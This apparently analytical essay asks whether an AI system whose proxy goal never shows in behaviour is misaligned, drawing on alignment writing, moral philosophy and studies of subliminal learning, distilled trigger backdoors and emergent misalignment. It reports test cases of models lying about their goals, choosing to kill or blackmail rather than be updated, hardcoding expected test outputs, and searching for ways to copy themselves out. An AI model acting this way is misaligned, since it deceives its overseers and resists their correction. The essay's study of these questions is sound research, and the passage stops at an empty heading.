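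A single motive could also supply both the task and its limits. A system that cares about following instructions pursues profit only because the instructions call for it, and avoids lying for the same reason. If its grasp of "following instructions" breaks down in an unfamiliar situation, its drive to make money may break down too. Developers can cope more easily with a system that becomes useless in strange circumstances than with one that keeps pursuing profit without restraint. But the drive and the restraint are not guaranteed to weaken together, and a system that kept pursuing the target while misunderstanding the limits would be dangerous.

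The reader who objected to the comparison with classifiers also doubted that training would produce such a motive. This reader argued that because developers reward results, the system's main planning ability will aim at results, and the rules will form an outer shell around it. On this view, rules go deeper in people because their motives depend heavily on self-image and approval. Carlsmith raises a related doubt, which he doesn't claim to have ruled out, that advanced minds may have a strong tendency to pursue their own ends and resist taking orders. If they do, a filter might work in every test and still fail when the potential gain became large enough.

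### Values that are wrong in some contexts

An earlier argument, published by an alignment researcher in 2022, starts by defining a value as an influence on decisions that is active in some contexts and not in others. Someone's love of candy might consist of thousands of small tendencies, such as grabbing candy when it comes into view, planning to get some when hungry and low on sugar, and salivating on hearing the word. The person would still value candy if the salivating disappeared, or if a slightly different level of hunger triggered the planning. But replacing "candy" with "flowers" in all of these tendencies would change the value, producing someone who eats flowers when hungry.

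According to the same researcher, how much a defect matters depends partly on how often the relevant context comes up. One example is a man who is kind and considerate everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes angry and abusive towards his wife. As long as he doesn't start out in that house and knows what happens to him there, the rest of his values will lead him to stay away from it and try to get rid of the tendency.

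A mismatch could stay latent this way without outside controls, because the system itself would avoid the divergent cases, but only if it knows about the flaw and mostly disapproves of it. A corner-seeking mouse would do neither. By its own standard, nothing goes wrong in a maze with the cheese elsewhere, so it has no reason to avoid one. The example of a system that avoids divergent cases fits one with mostly good values and one bad influence much better than it fits one with a consistent proxy.

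The 2022 argument also covers systems that try to please a judge. A mother who wants her son to work hard at school, for example, could raise him to care about working hard, or to care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. A boy who cares about her judgement gains from any plan that fools her, so if he is clever enough, her judgement has to be right about every plan he could think of. A boy who cares about the work itself gains nothing by fooling himself, because he would then do less work. He will therefore avoid thoughts that would corrupt his own sense of what counts as work, and nobody needs to check that sense against every imaginable case.

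In a later exchange about training an AI system to value diamonds, the researcher drew the same contrast in terms of situations. Developers may have to reward the system correctly in the situations it actually encounters, until it can steer its own training. That is very different from guaranteeing a correct verdict in every situation it might have encountered. The other participant pointed out that errors in the situations it does encounter could be enough to do harm. If a few pieces of cubic zirconia were mixed in with the diamonds, the system's values would shift towards something slightly different, and if many similar concepts lay close together, nothing would correct the shift. Avoiding such errors is still a much smaller task than covering every possible situation.

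Another critic thought that the conflict between the boy and his mother had only been hidden. Suppose a system and its designers both value diamonds but have different concepts of what a diamond is. If the system discovers that some cheap material counts as diamond by its own concept, it will treat this as an excellent new way of making diamonds, while its designers will consider it a loophole. The system will protect its own concept from corruption, even where that concept differs from its designers'.

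This objection is strong when a system searches widely for new ways to satisfy its values. It is weaker when the two concepts agree about everything the system will actually encounter, including whatever it finds by searching. In that case, the system's adherence to its own concept even helps, because it keeps that concept from drifting away from the designers'. There is therefore good reason to require agreement only in actual situations, not hypothetical ones, as long as the actual ones include those the system will seek out.

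### Safe for a given use

Defenders of the word "aligned" can also argue that a stricter standard would exclude people. Suppose Bob and Sally disagree about honesty in some far-fetched cases. At most one of them has exactly the right concept, but nobody would conclude that the other is dishonest. If people can deserve trust even though their concepts are slightly wrong somewhere, it seems arbitrary to refuse to call an AI system aligned because it would err in a case it will never encounter.

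Carlsmith claims less than this. As with practical PS-alignment, he is considering the abilities a system actually has and the inputs it actually receives, and he would not trust such a system with unlimited power over the future. He is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which could do valuable work on alignment while developers can still restrict their options. He thinks it might be enough for these systems to follow instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of 2025, because if a few copies went rogue on especially weird inputs, people could use the rest to deal with the problem. This relies on the copies receiving different inputs. Copies of one model share any latent mismatch, so a situation that reached all of them at once could make them all go rogue.

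He thinks relying on powerful systems with strange and poorly understood drives might work, but he calls it "extremely scary" and says developers should try extremely hard not to bet on it. He wants them to use earlier systems to help find a way to build later ones whose motives people can understand and control, before anyone has to depend on a superintelligence that happens to behave well.

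## What is the case for calling it misaligned even so?

Carlsmith was answering a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to judge a powerful AI system only by the situations it will actually meet. He thinks a system that would do harm in some other situation already has something wrong with it, even if that situation never arises. Moral philosophers have made similar claims about people, such as a shopkeeper who is honest only because honesty is good for business. But those claims concern people's characters and relationships, and it is not obvious whether they also show that a system is misaligned.

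### The omnipotence test

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, asks developers to imagine that their AI system suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If it would then do something terrible, Yudkowsky says they should treat that as a bug in their current program, because only the system's ignorance and weakness are protecting people from it. He asks why anyone would write such a program instead of a different one.

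A system can pass the test without using unlimited power well. It only has to stay aligned, cause no catastrophe, or fail safely, for instance by noticing that something strange has happened and suspending itself. A system with the wrong goal can therefore pass. Suppose the corner-seeking mouse could suddenly rearrange the world at will. If it wants only to reach the top-left corner of its maze, it will put itself there at once, next to the cheese, and harm nobody. If it wants to reach as many top-left corners as possible, it might turn the building, and then the street, into tiny empty mazes.

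To explain why a hypothetical failure counts as a present bug, Yudkowsky gives an example about rockets. Suppose NASA, the American space agency, found that an alignment of four planets would crash its code and make a rocket's engines explode. Its engineers would not reassure themselves that no such alignment was due for a hundred years. They would say they had found a major bug, because a correct program doesn't blow up the rocket wherever the planets are. The inference seems to go like this:

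1. In some situation, however unlikely, the program would do harm.
2. A program that handled that general kind of situation correctly would do no harm there.
3. So this program mishandles the general kind, and other situations of that kind may set it off too.

The bug is urgent because it suggests that the code may fail in other situations. For example, the code might crash because its table of nearby bodies has room for only three entries, in which case three planets and a comet would crash it just as four planets in a row would. Suppose the engineers think there is a 90% chance that the fault is general in this way and a 10% chance that only the four planets can trigger it. Suppose also that, if the fault is general, one mission in 200 meets some other combination that triggers it. Over 100 missions, a general fault would then have about a 39% chance of causing at least one crash. The overall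 chance of losing a rocket is therefore about 35%, even if everyone is certain that the four planets will never line up.

Ruling out the one failure someone thought of therefore doesn't provide much reassurance. But if the mismatch is truly latent, the comet never comes either, and the chance of losing a rocket to it is zero. The program still mishandles a general kind of case, which software engineers would call a dormant fault, but they would not conclude that the rocket is unsafe on missions where the fault stays dormant.

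Yudkowsky would probably object that nobody can stipulate that a mismatch will stay latent. He writes that people face obstacles to becoming extremely confident about the limits of an advanced system's power or speed, and he doesn't want safety to depend on their guesses. That is a good reason to distrust a developer who promises that a mismatch will stay latent, but it concerns what developers can know and doesn't show that a mismatch that does stay latent is harmful.

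### A bug that NASA flew with

The space shuttle's software had a fault of this kind. Its designers had expected it to run only for short periods, so the computers did not recognize the end of a calendar year, according to Nextgov's *Shuttle's clock could mean bad time for space program* (2006). The Associated Press reported that NASA had never had a shuttle in space on 31 December or 1 January. Joan Higginbotham, an astronaut on the flight planned for December 2006, said nobody was really sure how the computers would behave. NASA aimed to launch early enough for the 12-day mission to end before New Year. It also considered waiting until January or restarting the software in orbit.

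Managers also asked for a plan that would cover every year until the shuttle retired, and Moses (2007) responded in *Space Shuttle Program Year-End Roll-Over (YERO)*. Bergin (2007) reported in *NASA solves YERO problem for shuttle* that the engineers recommended a change to the flight software and new ground procedures.

NASA did treat the shuttle's year-end problem as a fault worth removing, as Yudkowsky would expect. But it had already flown the shuttle for 25 years with the fault in place. It could do that because it knew exactly when the danger would come and could schedule launches to avoid it. Developers of an AI system with a learned proxy seldom know in advance exactly when the proxy would depart from the intended goal.

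Yudkowsky's suggested remedies also fall well short of giving the system a perfect goal. He would have the system pause itself whenever it gained an ability that nobody had approved, because the common plan of having programmers watch for sudden gains and press a pause button works only if they can react in time. He would also have developers list the kinds of plan the system may use, rather than the kinds it may not, so that any new kind it suddenly discovered would be forbidden by default. A mouse built this way would pass the test because it would stop in front of an unfamiliar door, though its goal would still be wrong.

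### Unlikely or safe?

Paul Christiano addressed the question of likelihood in a discussion beneath the copy of the article on Arbital, a reference website that carried many of Yudkowsky's essays. He asked whether the test required an AI system made of many parts, or a world with many AI systems, to be safe even if one part became omniscient and the others didn't. He thought that would be nice to have but ambitious. He didn't expect huge differences in power to arise unnoticed in normal operation, so whether to design for them depended on an empirical question.

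Christiano also anticipated the objection that if a system fails when the difference is large enough, it's unclear why we should trust that the real difference is small enough. He didn't find this compelling where people could say fairly precisely how small the difference had to be. Suppose one part of a coding assistant writes programs and another part checks them, and the checker catches every dangerous program as long as the writer is less than twice as capable as the checker. If developers measure the writer at 1.2 times as capable, they know how far it is below that limit.

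The person who replied to him said that a system which behaves unsafely when one part gets too far ahead is simply bad, and that its designers should have made it detect the gap and then limit the stronger part or shut down. The same person pressed him to name the mechanism that would keep such a system safe. Another participant pointed out that Christiano had called the scenario unlikely, not safe.

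Both sides could agree about what the assistant would do if its writer became ten times as capable as its checker. They disagreed about whether that was worth designing against, and the answer surely depends on how much effort the safeguard takes. An automatic stop may be easy to add, in which case it would be foolish to leave it out. Training a system until its goal is right in every conceivable situation would take far more work, if anyone can do it at all.

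Christiano's point also exposes a weakness in the inference from the four planets. Every bridge would collapse under a heavy enough load, but nobody calls that a design flaw if engineers know the limit and traffic stays far below it. Some failing cases show that a designer overlooked something, while others only show the limits of the intended use. The corner-seeking mouse is hard to classify because its designers did overlook something, but an owner who knows about it can treat "cheese in the corner only" as a condition of use. The comparison with bridges is also imperfect, because an AI system might seek out conditions beyond its limit and a bridge can't.

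### A search that should not be running

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* addresses the worry about systems that go looking for trouble. It is the rule that designers should never set up a conflict between an advanced AI system and the people operating it. If the system has an off-switch, their first thought should be how to make the system want the switch to exist, not how to guard the switch against it. They may still keep the system off the internet, but only as a fallback. Nuclear power plants similarly have concrete shells in case the core melts, but nobody runs a plant intending to rely on the shell.

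The argument's first premise is that a capable system chooses its actions by searching through strategies. Suppose it searches for a way onto the internet, and the safety plan is that the search will find nothing. The designers must then have thought of every route the system might, and they could hardly be confident of that. Even if the search finds nothing, they have used computing power on an attempt to defeat them. The article compares this to building a toaster with a heating element and a tiny refrigerator to cool the toast back down.

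This is a stronger objection to some latent mismatches than the omnipotence test is, because it concerns something the system actually does. An assistant might check every morning whether it could copy itself to an outside server, find that it can't, and then do excellent work for the rest of the day. Its owners would never see a problem, but it would be spending part of each day working against them, so "misaligned" seems the right word for it even if it never finds a way to copy itself.

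The mouse does not do this. As long as the dispensers stay where they are, searching for a route to the corner is the same as searching for a route to the cheese. There could also be an assistant that would look for a way out only if somebody left a server unguarded, which nobody ever does. That assistant fails the omnipotence test, but it never runs a harmful search or comes into conflict with its operators.

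Having the intended goal doesn't guarantee that a system meets the principle, either. A robot that wants exactly what its owner wants, a cup of coffee, has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't fetch coffee when it is off. If its designers make it value having an off-switch, it still won't want anyone to press the switch. If they make it want the switch to work whenever people choose to press it, it has a reason to influence their choice. If they make it want to shut down once someone presses the switch, it may first build a helper to finish the job. Arbital's article treats how to implement the principle as an open problem.

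In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, Alex Turner (2022) cites the principle to support his own view, which underlies the example of the boy who learns to care about his mother's judgement instead of hard work. He compares designs that rely on a judge to building a superintelligent sociopath who cares only about toasters, then arranging the world so that the only way to make toasters is to make diamonds. The sociopath has a latent mismatch, since the proxy goal is toasters and the intended goal is diamonds. Turner allows that such an arrangement may be possible but calls it deeply unwise. The bolted dispensers are the same kind of arrangement, though much less depends on the bolts.

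### Two kinds of helpful AI

In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast the motives of two AI systems. One deeply wants to be helpful, while the other has stranger and more complicated drives that "happen to line up with helpfulness under typical conditions" but would prefer other conditions and outcomes even more. Both would be helpful to most users most of the time, so they say one has to look at edge cases to tell them apart.

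They compare this with human evolution. In prehistoric conditions, people's desires led them to pass on their genes fairly well. Birth rates collapsed after people invented contraception, which showed that these weren't desires for descendants as such. People who lived ten thousand years ago presumably had much the same desires, but they had no contraceptive pill, so their behavior didn't reveal this.

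Not every latent mismatch fits their description, because of the part about preferring other conditions. The corner-seeking mouse has no such preference.

Yudkowsky and Soares find the edge cases of 2025 worrying. In tests, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, faked legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware. In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine models out of ten chose to kill a person, or at least acted out that choice, rather than undergo an update. In ordinary use, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on hard coding tasks, sometimes by returning the values that a test expected. Chatbots also reinforced some users' delusions, though they would readily explain that doing so is harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as early evidence that a system can know what friendliness requires without acting on it.

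In the cases from ordinary use, anyone could see the gap between what the systems did and what their makers wanted, so the mismatch was not merely latent. These cases are good evidence against complacency about chatbots, but they don't bear on whether a gap that never shows would be misalignment. The test results are more relevant because the testers created situations that users might never create. They suggest that a chatbot could have some alarming dispositions and still converse pleasantly for years.

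Even these results are mixed. Anthropic thought the released version of Opus 4 behaved roughly like other models. It found that the model's extreme actions were rare and hard to elicit, though more common than in earlier models. A system with mostly good motives and a few bad habits might produce the same incidents as one with entirely alien motives.

Edge cases are evidence of a difference in motives, but the difference could exist without them. If no edge case ever arose, a system that wants to help and one that pursues a proxy would always be equally helpful. Under Christiano's definition, still only the first would be aligned.

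Yudkowsky and Soares also stress that people grow modern AI systems rather than craft them. In 2016, Yudkowsky asked why one wouldn't just write different code. That question is less forceful for a trained system, because nobody writes its goal directly and retraining may make it worse. So a system that fails the omnipotence test may be faulty and still be the best one available.

### The merchant in a busy market

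Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, describes a merchant who charges everyone, even a child, the same fair price. Where there is a lot of trade, a prudent merchant does this for his own advantage. His customers get honest service, but Kant says this isn't enough to conclude that he acts from duty or from principles of honesty.

Kant's complaint is partly about reliability. He writes that conduct that matches the moral law without being done for its sake is "only contingent and precarious", because other motives will now and then produce lawful actions but more often unlawful ones. A merchant who acts from self-interest will charge honest prices in a busy market, but he might overcharge a lone traveller who will never come back. If he trades only in the busy market until he retires, though, his motives never harm his customers.

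The rest of the complaint applies no matter whom the merchant meets. For Kant, an action has moral worth only if the person does it from duty, so the merchant's fair prices have none, and neither does the kindness of someone who simply enjoys making others happy. Kant ranks such kindness with a love of honour, which at its best deserves "praise and encouragement, but not esteem".

This is a judgement about merit, and it doesn't distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one. A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants the corner both act from inclination, and neither has any notion of duty. If a lack of moral worth made the mouse that wants the corner misaligned, it would also make the mouse the designers wanted misaligned.

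Kant's standard can favour a design that an engineer would avoid. Velleman, writing about the *Groundwork*, contrasts a shopkeeper who gives correct change to attract customers with one who would rather shortchange them and refrains only because it is forbidden. Kant finds moral worth in the second. That shopkeeper might well pass the omnipotence test too, since he would refuse to cheat even if he were sure of getting away with it. But nobody designing a shopkeeper would give it a wish to cheat and then add a sense of duty strong enough to restrain that wish. They would build one that likes giving correct change, and Kant would find no moral worth in its honesty.

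### Friendship, honesty and respect

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) that some of the most important things people give each other depend on more than what they actually do. A friend must be "robustly, not just accidentally, attentive to your needs". Someone who helps you move house, but would have dropped you if you had lost your job last week, has given you help but not friendship, even though you kept your job.

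In *Restating the claims*, a reply to critics, Pettit (2018) says that love involves care, honesty involves telling the truth, and respect involves restraint. On his account, to give someone love on a particular occasion, you must care for them then and also be disposed to care for them across many variations on that occasion. These variations exclude cases where the reasons for caring no longer apply, where something more important overrides them, or where you can't act on them. But they include some very improbable cases. A lover should still care, for instance, if the beloved turned out to have a name the lover disliked, as might happen to Jack in Oscar Wilde's comedy.

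Pettit gives a reason to care about cases that will almost certainly never happen. He argues that when nature decides an outcome, people want a good result to be probable, so they are happy with a vaccine that makes an infection unlikely. If the outcome depends on another person's will, they also want the good result to be secure against that person's whims, weaknesses and changes of feeling, which is why they welcome the protection of the law even among people who wish them well.

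A disposition can also outlast every opportunity to act on it. Pettit says that a gold-digger who sponges off a rich man still has the disposition to do so after the man loses his money. In the same way, the owner who bolts down the cheese dispensers doesn't change the mouse's disposition.

By Pettit's standard, a "schmonest" assistant gives its users true answers but may not give them honesty. Hurley, in a review of *The Robust Demands of the Good*, illustrates the difference with two people who tell you the truth, one out of honesty and the other because it is to their advantage. Both perform the same act, and it is equally right. But only the honest person does something good in Pettit's richer sense, because the other would deceive you as soon as that was to their advantage.

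How far this applies to an AI system depends partly on whether the danger it poses is more like a danger from nature or from somebody's will. The mouse doesn't deliberate about whether to let its owner down. It would fail in a maze with scattered cheese much as a battery fails in the cold, so by Pettit's reasoning a low enough probability of failure should satisfy its owner. An assistant that weighs whether to tell the truth is more like the people Pettit has in mind, and someone who confides in it has a better reason than the mouse's owner to want security.

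Hurley's objection makes it hard to blame the missing friendship on a mismatch. He imagines a stranger who has been permanently conditioned, by a procedure like the one in *A Clockwork Orange*, to favour him, perhaps more reliably than his friends do. He might value the favours, but he wouldn't think he had gained a friend. If so, good treatment in all relevant circumstances isn't enough for friendship. A machine whose training made it favour its user in every conceivable situation might not be a friend either, and correcting its proxy goal would not make it one.

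Andrić (2019), in *Consequentialism and Robust Goods*, argues more broadly that Pettit's moral theory implies very implausible judgements about value. One could accept that and still think that a fair-weather friend is not a real friend. This everyday observation shows that something can be missing from a relationship in which nothing ever goes wrong. But it is a reason to call a *system* misaligned only if the designers intended the system to provide that kind of relationship, as they might for a companion or a confidential adviser, but hardly for a mouse that fetches cheese.

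### Kind masters

Pettit thinks respect requires both a good disposition and laws that constrain people to show it. His example is Torvald in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. As Pettit imagines him, Torvald is devoted to his wife Nora and has no wish to control her. He still dominates her, because the law of the time gives him power over what she reads, what she wears and whom she sees, so she does as she likes only with his permission.

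This idea comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, in which freedom means the absence of domination. On Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to track the interests and opinions of the people it affects.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies the definition to superintelligent AI. He starts from AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow says that even pets with kind owners depend on their owners' whims. An AI system that interferes only for people's good doesn't avoid the problem, since a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Asking people what they want isn't enough either, because citizens of a free state can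 also overthrow a government that stops listening, and a superintelligence could presumably defeat any attempt to overthrow it.

Even a guarantee that the system will never want to harm anyone doesn't satisfy Sparrow, because the system could still do so if it wanted to. He would require that it *could not* act against people's interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He also points out that locking in its motives would make any difference between its fixed idea of people's interests and their own more dangerous.

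This complaint is about power and has little to do with the system's goal, though like the complaint about latent mismatches, it concerns things a system never does. A superintelligence whose goal agreed with the intended one in every possible situation would still dominate people if they had no way to restrain it. The corner-seeking mouse has the wrong goal but dominates nobody, because its owner can pick it up and put it in a box. Sparrow is describing a bad relationship between people and a system, and his remedy is to halt research that might lead to superintelligence, not to align it more precisely.

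Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same argument would give people a reason to hope that God doesn't exist, since a perfectly good God could also interfere in their choices and they could not remove him from power. Anyone who would welcome such a God has to reject one of Sparrow's premises, and Luck suggests rejecting the premise that people should want to be completely free. In Luck's example, a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilization that might come to threaten it. A friendly superintelligence can stop the slaughter only if it is able to act against human interests. Luck thinks the world with the intervention is better, although people there are less free. Luck also cites Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should have the power to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy that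 matter more.

A convinced republican could accept the conclusion about God. And Luck's reply covers only a master that would never act against people's interests for the wrong reasons. Luck isn't confident that a superintelligence would be such a master. A latent mismatch might matter here. Suppose a superintelligence pursued a proxy that led it to intervene in every case that came up where intervening was right, and in no others. It would do everything that Luck's good master does, but for other reasons, so on a strict reading Luck's defence would not cover it.

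## Can a mismatch that never shows in behaviour still have effects?

A latent mismatch could have real consequences even while the mouse in the bolted building goes on fetching cheese. The owner might copy the mouse's network, train another mouse on its routes, or cancel the order for a spare. Outsiders might study the mouse and change their plans. Someone who calls the mouse aligned can accept every claim about what it would do elsewhere and reply that none of it ever happens, but that reply assumes the mismatch matters only counterfactually and leaves out these possible effects.

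Some of these consequences come from the mismatch and others from what people believe about it. One way to tell is to imagine that the system had the intended goal but everyone's beliefs stayed the same. If the consequence would disappear, the mismatch is one of its causes. If it would also disappear when only the beliefs changed, it depends on both the mismatch and the beliefs.

### Owls in the numbers

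Developers often train a new AI model, the "student", on the outputs of an existing one, the "teacher", a process called distillation. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from outputs unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* describes an experiment in which they prompted OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to owls and trained a student on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a neutral teacher.

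Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that students of a teacher that gave malicious answers also became more likely to give them, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Merve Hickok, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, suspected that meaningful traces had survived the filter. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could identify which of them went with a trait no better than chance. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) checked this with a simple classifier, which scored 0.53 at distinguishing the numbers of a teacher that favoured pandas from ordinary ones, where guessing scores 0.5.

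In experiments by Cloud and colleagues, the trait passed only between very similar networks, such as two versions of one base model. Their theorem helps to explain why. As *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) states it, if teacher and student start from the same parameters, a small enough step of imitation on any data can't move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the loss that trained the teacher.

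A simplified version of the reasoning is short. Let d be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in parameters into a change in outputs, here the probabilities of each next number. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by Jd. One step of training to remove that difference moves the student in the direction JᵀJd, and the overlap of this direction with d is:

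d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the student moves partly towards the teacher or, at worst, sideways. The overlap is zero only when Jd is zero, that is, when the trait makes no difference to the teacher's numbers.

If two teachers would give the same outputs with the same probabilities, students trained on those outputs will turn out alike. But a mismatch can stay latent even when the outputs differ, because many outputs may be equally good by the intended goal. An owner who wants number sequences, for example, doesn't care which valid sequence comes next. A teacher used only for that task would always satisfy its owner, yet its choices among equally good sequences could pass on the trait.

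### How reliably traits pass on

Later studies found that subliminal learning is real but inconsistent. Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed it in two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. One Qwen student mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a control student. But Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers generated by teachers that favoured those animals, and a third model, Ministral, showed almost no effect.

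*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a training method that takes less compute because it leaves a model's own parameters alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Traits passed on best with medium-sized adapters, and not at all when the researchers trained the whole network. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. A Qwen student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the prompt it had trained with. With an empty prompt, it mentioned them in 13%, compared with 9% for the untrained model.

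In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find transfer when they trained a whole network, though a much smaller one. They also found that teacher and student need not share a starting point, although transfer is much stronger when they do. When both were the same Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the target animal more than any control student did, and the typical increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in their initial parameters and the order of their training data, only 19% of students exceeded every control, with a typical increase of 0.8 points.

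Training a student model on more of a teacher's outputs can make the teacher's hidden traits more visible in the student. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained students on unrelated outputs from a teacher with an "evil" system prompt. With 10,000 examples, 10.7% of the students' answers were unsafe. With 40,000 examples, 33.7% were unsafe, compared with 2.0% for the control. A developer who checked only a small trial run could therefore underestimate how strongly the full run would pass on a trait.

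### Traits that stay silent

All these teachers would have shown their trait to anyone who asked the right question. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested something closer to a latent mismatch. They trained teachers to refuse any request containing a trigger, such as the word "BadMagic", and to behave normally otherwise. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of requests with the trigger. The researchers then trained students on the teachers' outputs, without any examples of the triggered behaviour.

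The result depended on how much of the teacher's output the student was trained on. Students trained only on the teacher's text refused triggered requests 1.7% of the time on average, slightly less often than models with no such training. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word refused 20% of the time on average, and 85.5% in the most extreme case. The trigger in that case consisted of common words such as "name" and "many", which ordinary prompts may well contain, but odd triggers like "BadMagic" still produced refusal rates of 41% to 46% in the same student. Most of these figures come from a single training run, so the exact percentages may not replicate.

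This fits the algebra above. A trait that depends on a trigger hardly changes the teacher's text while the trigger is absent, so a student trained on that text can learn almost nothing about the trait. The teacher's full probabilities reveal much smaller differences than its text does. A latent mismatch could therefore pass to a successor even if no user ever saw a sign of it. Copying the parameters passes on everything, matching the probabilities may pass on a good deal, and training on a modest amount of text may pass on almost nothing.

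Vo and colleagues followed a trait through three chains of ten models. Each model was a fresh copy of Qwen trained only on numbers generated by the previous model. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 56% in the first generation to 21% in the tenth. With an empty system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, although their internal activity was still shifted in the direction associated with the trait. When the researchers added that shift to a copy of Qwen that hadn't been through this training, it mentioned owls in 19% of its answers, even with the empty prompt.

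The first and fifth generations also didn't show the trait under the empty prompt, though both had passed it on while working under the usual prompt. An operator who used only the empty prompt would have seen nothing wrong with a model that could transmit the trait in another setting. Vo and colleagues didn't test whether a model would transmit the trait while working in the setting where it didn't show. They also picked two of their three chains because most of the teacher's output would survive the filter, so other chains might lose the trait sooner.

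Developers face a similar problem in practice. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes traits that Gemini models seem to inherit from their teacher models, including doubt that the year is 2026 and a tendency to resort to blackmail in one highly contrived test. The researchers trained a Gemini model on 10,000 prompts that another company's developers could also have used. It acquired both traits when a different Gemini model had written the answers, but not when other companies' models had. Removing the prompts that involved dates had almost no effect on the model's doubts about the year, but replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with another model's eliminated the doubts.

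The blackmail result is especially relevant because the tendency passed to a successor even though ordinary users may never create a situation like the one in the test. The researchers doubt that subliminal learning explains this, since the teacher and student had different starting parameters. Tang and colleagues' results slightly weaken that argument, but a simpler explanation is still that the teacher's answers contained milder versions of the behaviour.

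### When someone trains the system further

Developers also create successors when they fine-tune a system, giving it a little more training for a narrow purpose. This training can have surprisingly broad effects on behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on code with deliberate security flaws, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, using sets of 6,000 examples on other subjects. After training on bad car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

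Wang and colleagues found that a pattern of internal activity they call a "toxic persona" was already present in GPT-4o and grew stronger after the bad training. This does not necessarily mean that GPT-4o had a hidden bad goal all along. When they artificially strengthened the pattern in the original GPT-4o, that model gave malicious answers too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a similar set of patterns throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

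But representing villains isn't the same as having a villain's goal. Any model that can write a convincing villain needs some such representation, including a model with exactly the intended goal. The model also learned something about the author of the bad examples. When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broad effect disappeared. About 200 harmless examples were also enough to suppress the effect in the model trained on flawed code. Finally, a test of latent mismatch would have to compare two models that behaved alike beforehand but had different goals, and none of these experiments did that.

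The experiments show that good behaviour now is compatible with bad behaviour after a little more training, and that the system's internal state affects the outcome. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's activity before fine-tuning to partly predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards. Two systems with the same record of behaviour may also differ greatly inside. In *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), researchers rearranged a small network's internal activity until, across 1,024 images of digits, it formed a picture of two elephants, yet the network still sorted every image as before.

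A corner-seeking mouse and a cheese-seeking mouse might respond differently to the same further training, even if they had behaved identically until then. In Brown and Young's maze agents, goals from the first stage of training still affected choices after the second, which suggests that this can happen. The mismatch would then help determine what the next version became, regardless of what anyone believed about the current one.

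### Relying on the wrong goal

Designers who think a system has the intended goal will give it more to do. Suppose the mouse's owner is 95% sure that it wants cheese and is considering leasing a second building, where the cheese will be scattered. The new building would earn 10 a year with a cheese-seeking mouse and lose 100 with a corner-seeking one. The expected gain is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so the owner signs the lease. If the mouse starts work there and runs past the cheese, the mismatch has appeared in deployment, so it was never latent.

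Suppose instead that the building burns down before the mouse arrives. The mismatch stays latent, and the owner still owes the rent. But the owner would owe that rent even if the mouse had wanted cheese, because the owner would have held the same belief and signed the same lease. This also applies to a cancelled spare or a dismissed inspector. As long as the mismatch stays latent, the effects of relying on the system come from the belief, not from the mismatch. The main danger of relying on the system is that doing so will put it in a situation where the two goals diverge.

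Discovering a mismatch has effects of a different kind. If the owner first tries the mouse in a spare maze and sees it run past the cheese, the owner will turn down the lease and lose the income that a cheese-seeking mouse could have earned. This loss depends on both the mismatch and the owner's knowledge of it, because a cheese-seeking mouse would have passed the test. NASA similarly gave up possible flight dates when it scheduled shuttle flights to avoid New Year.

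### Threats that nobody carries out

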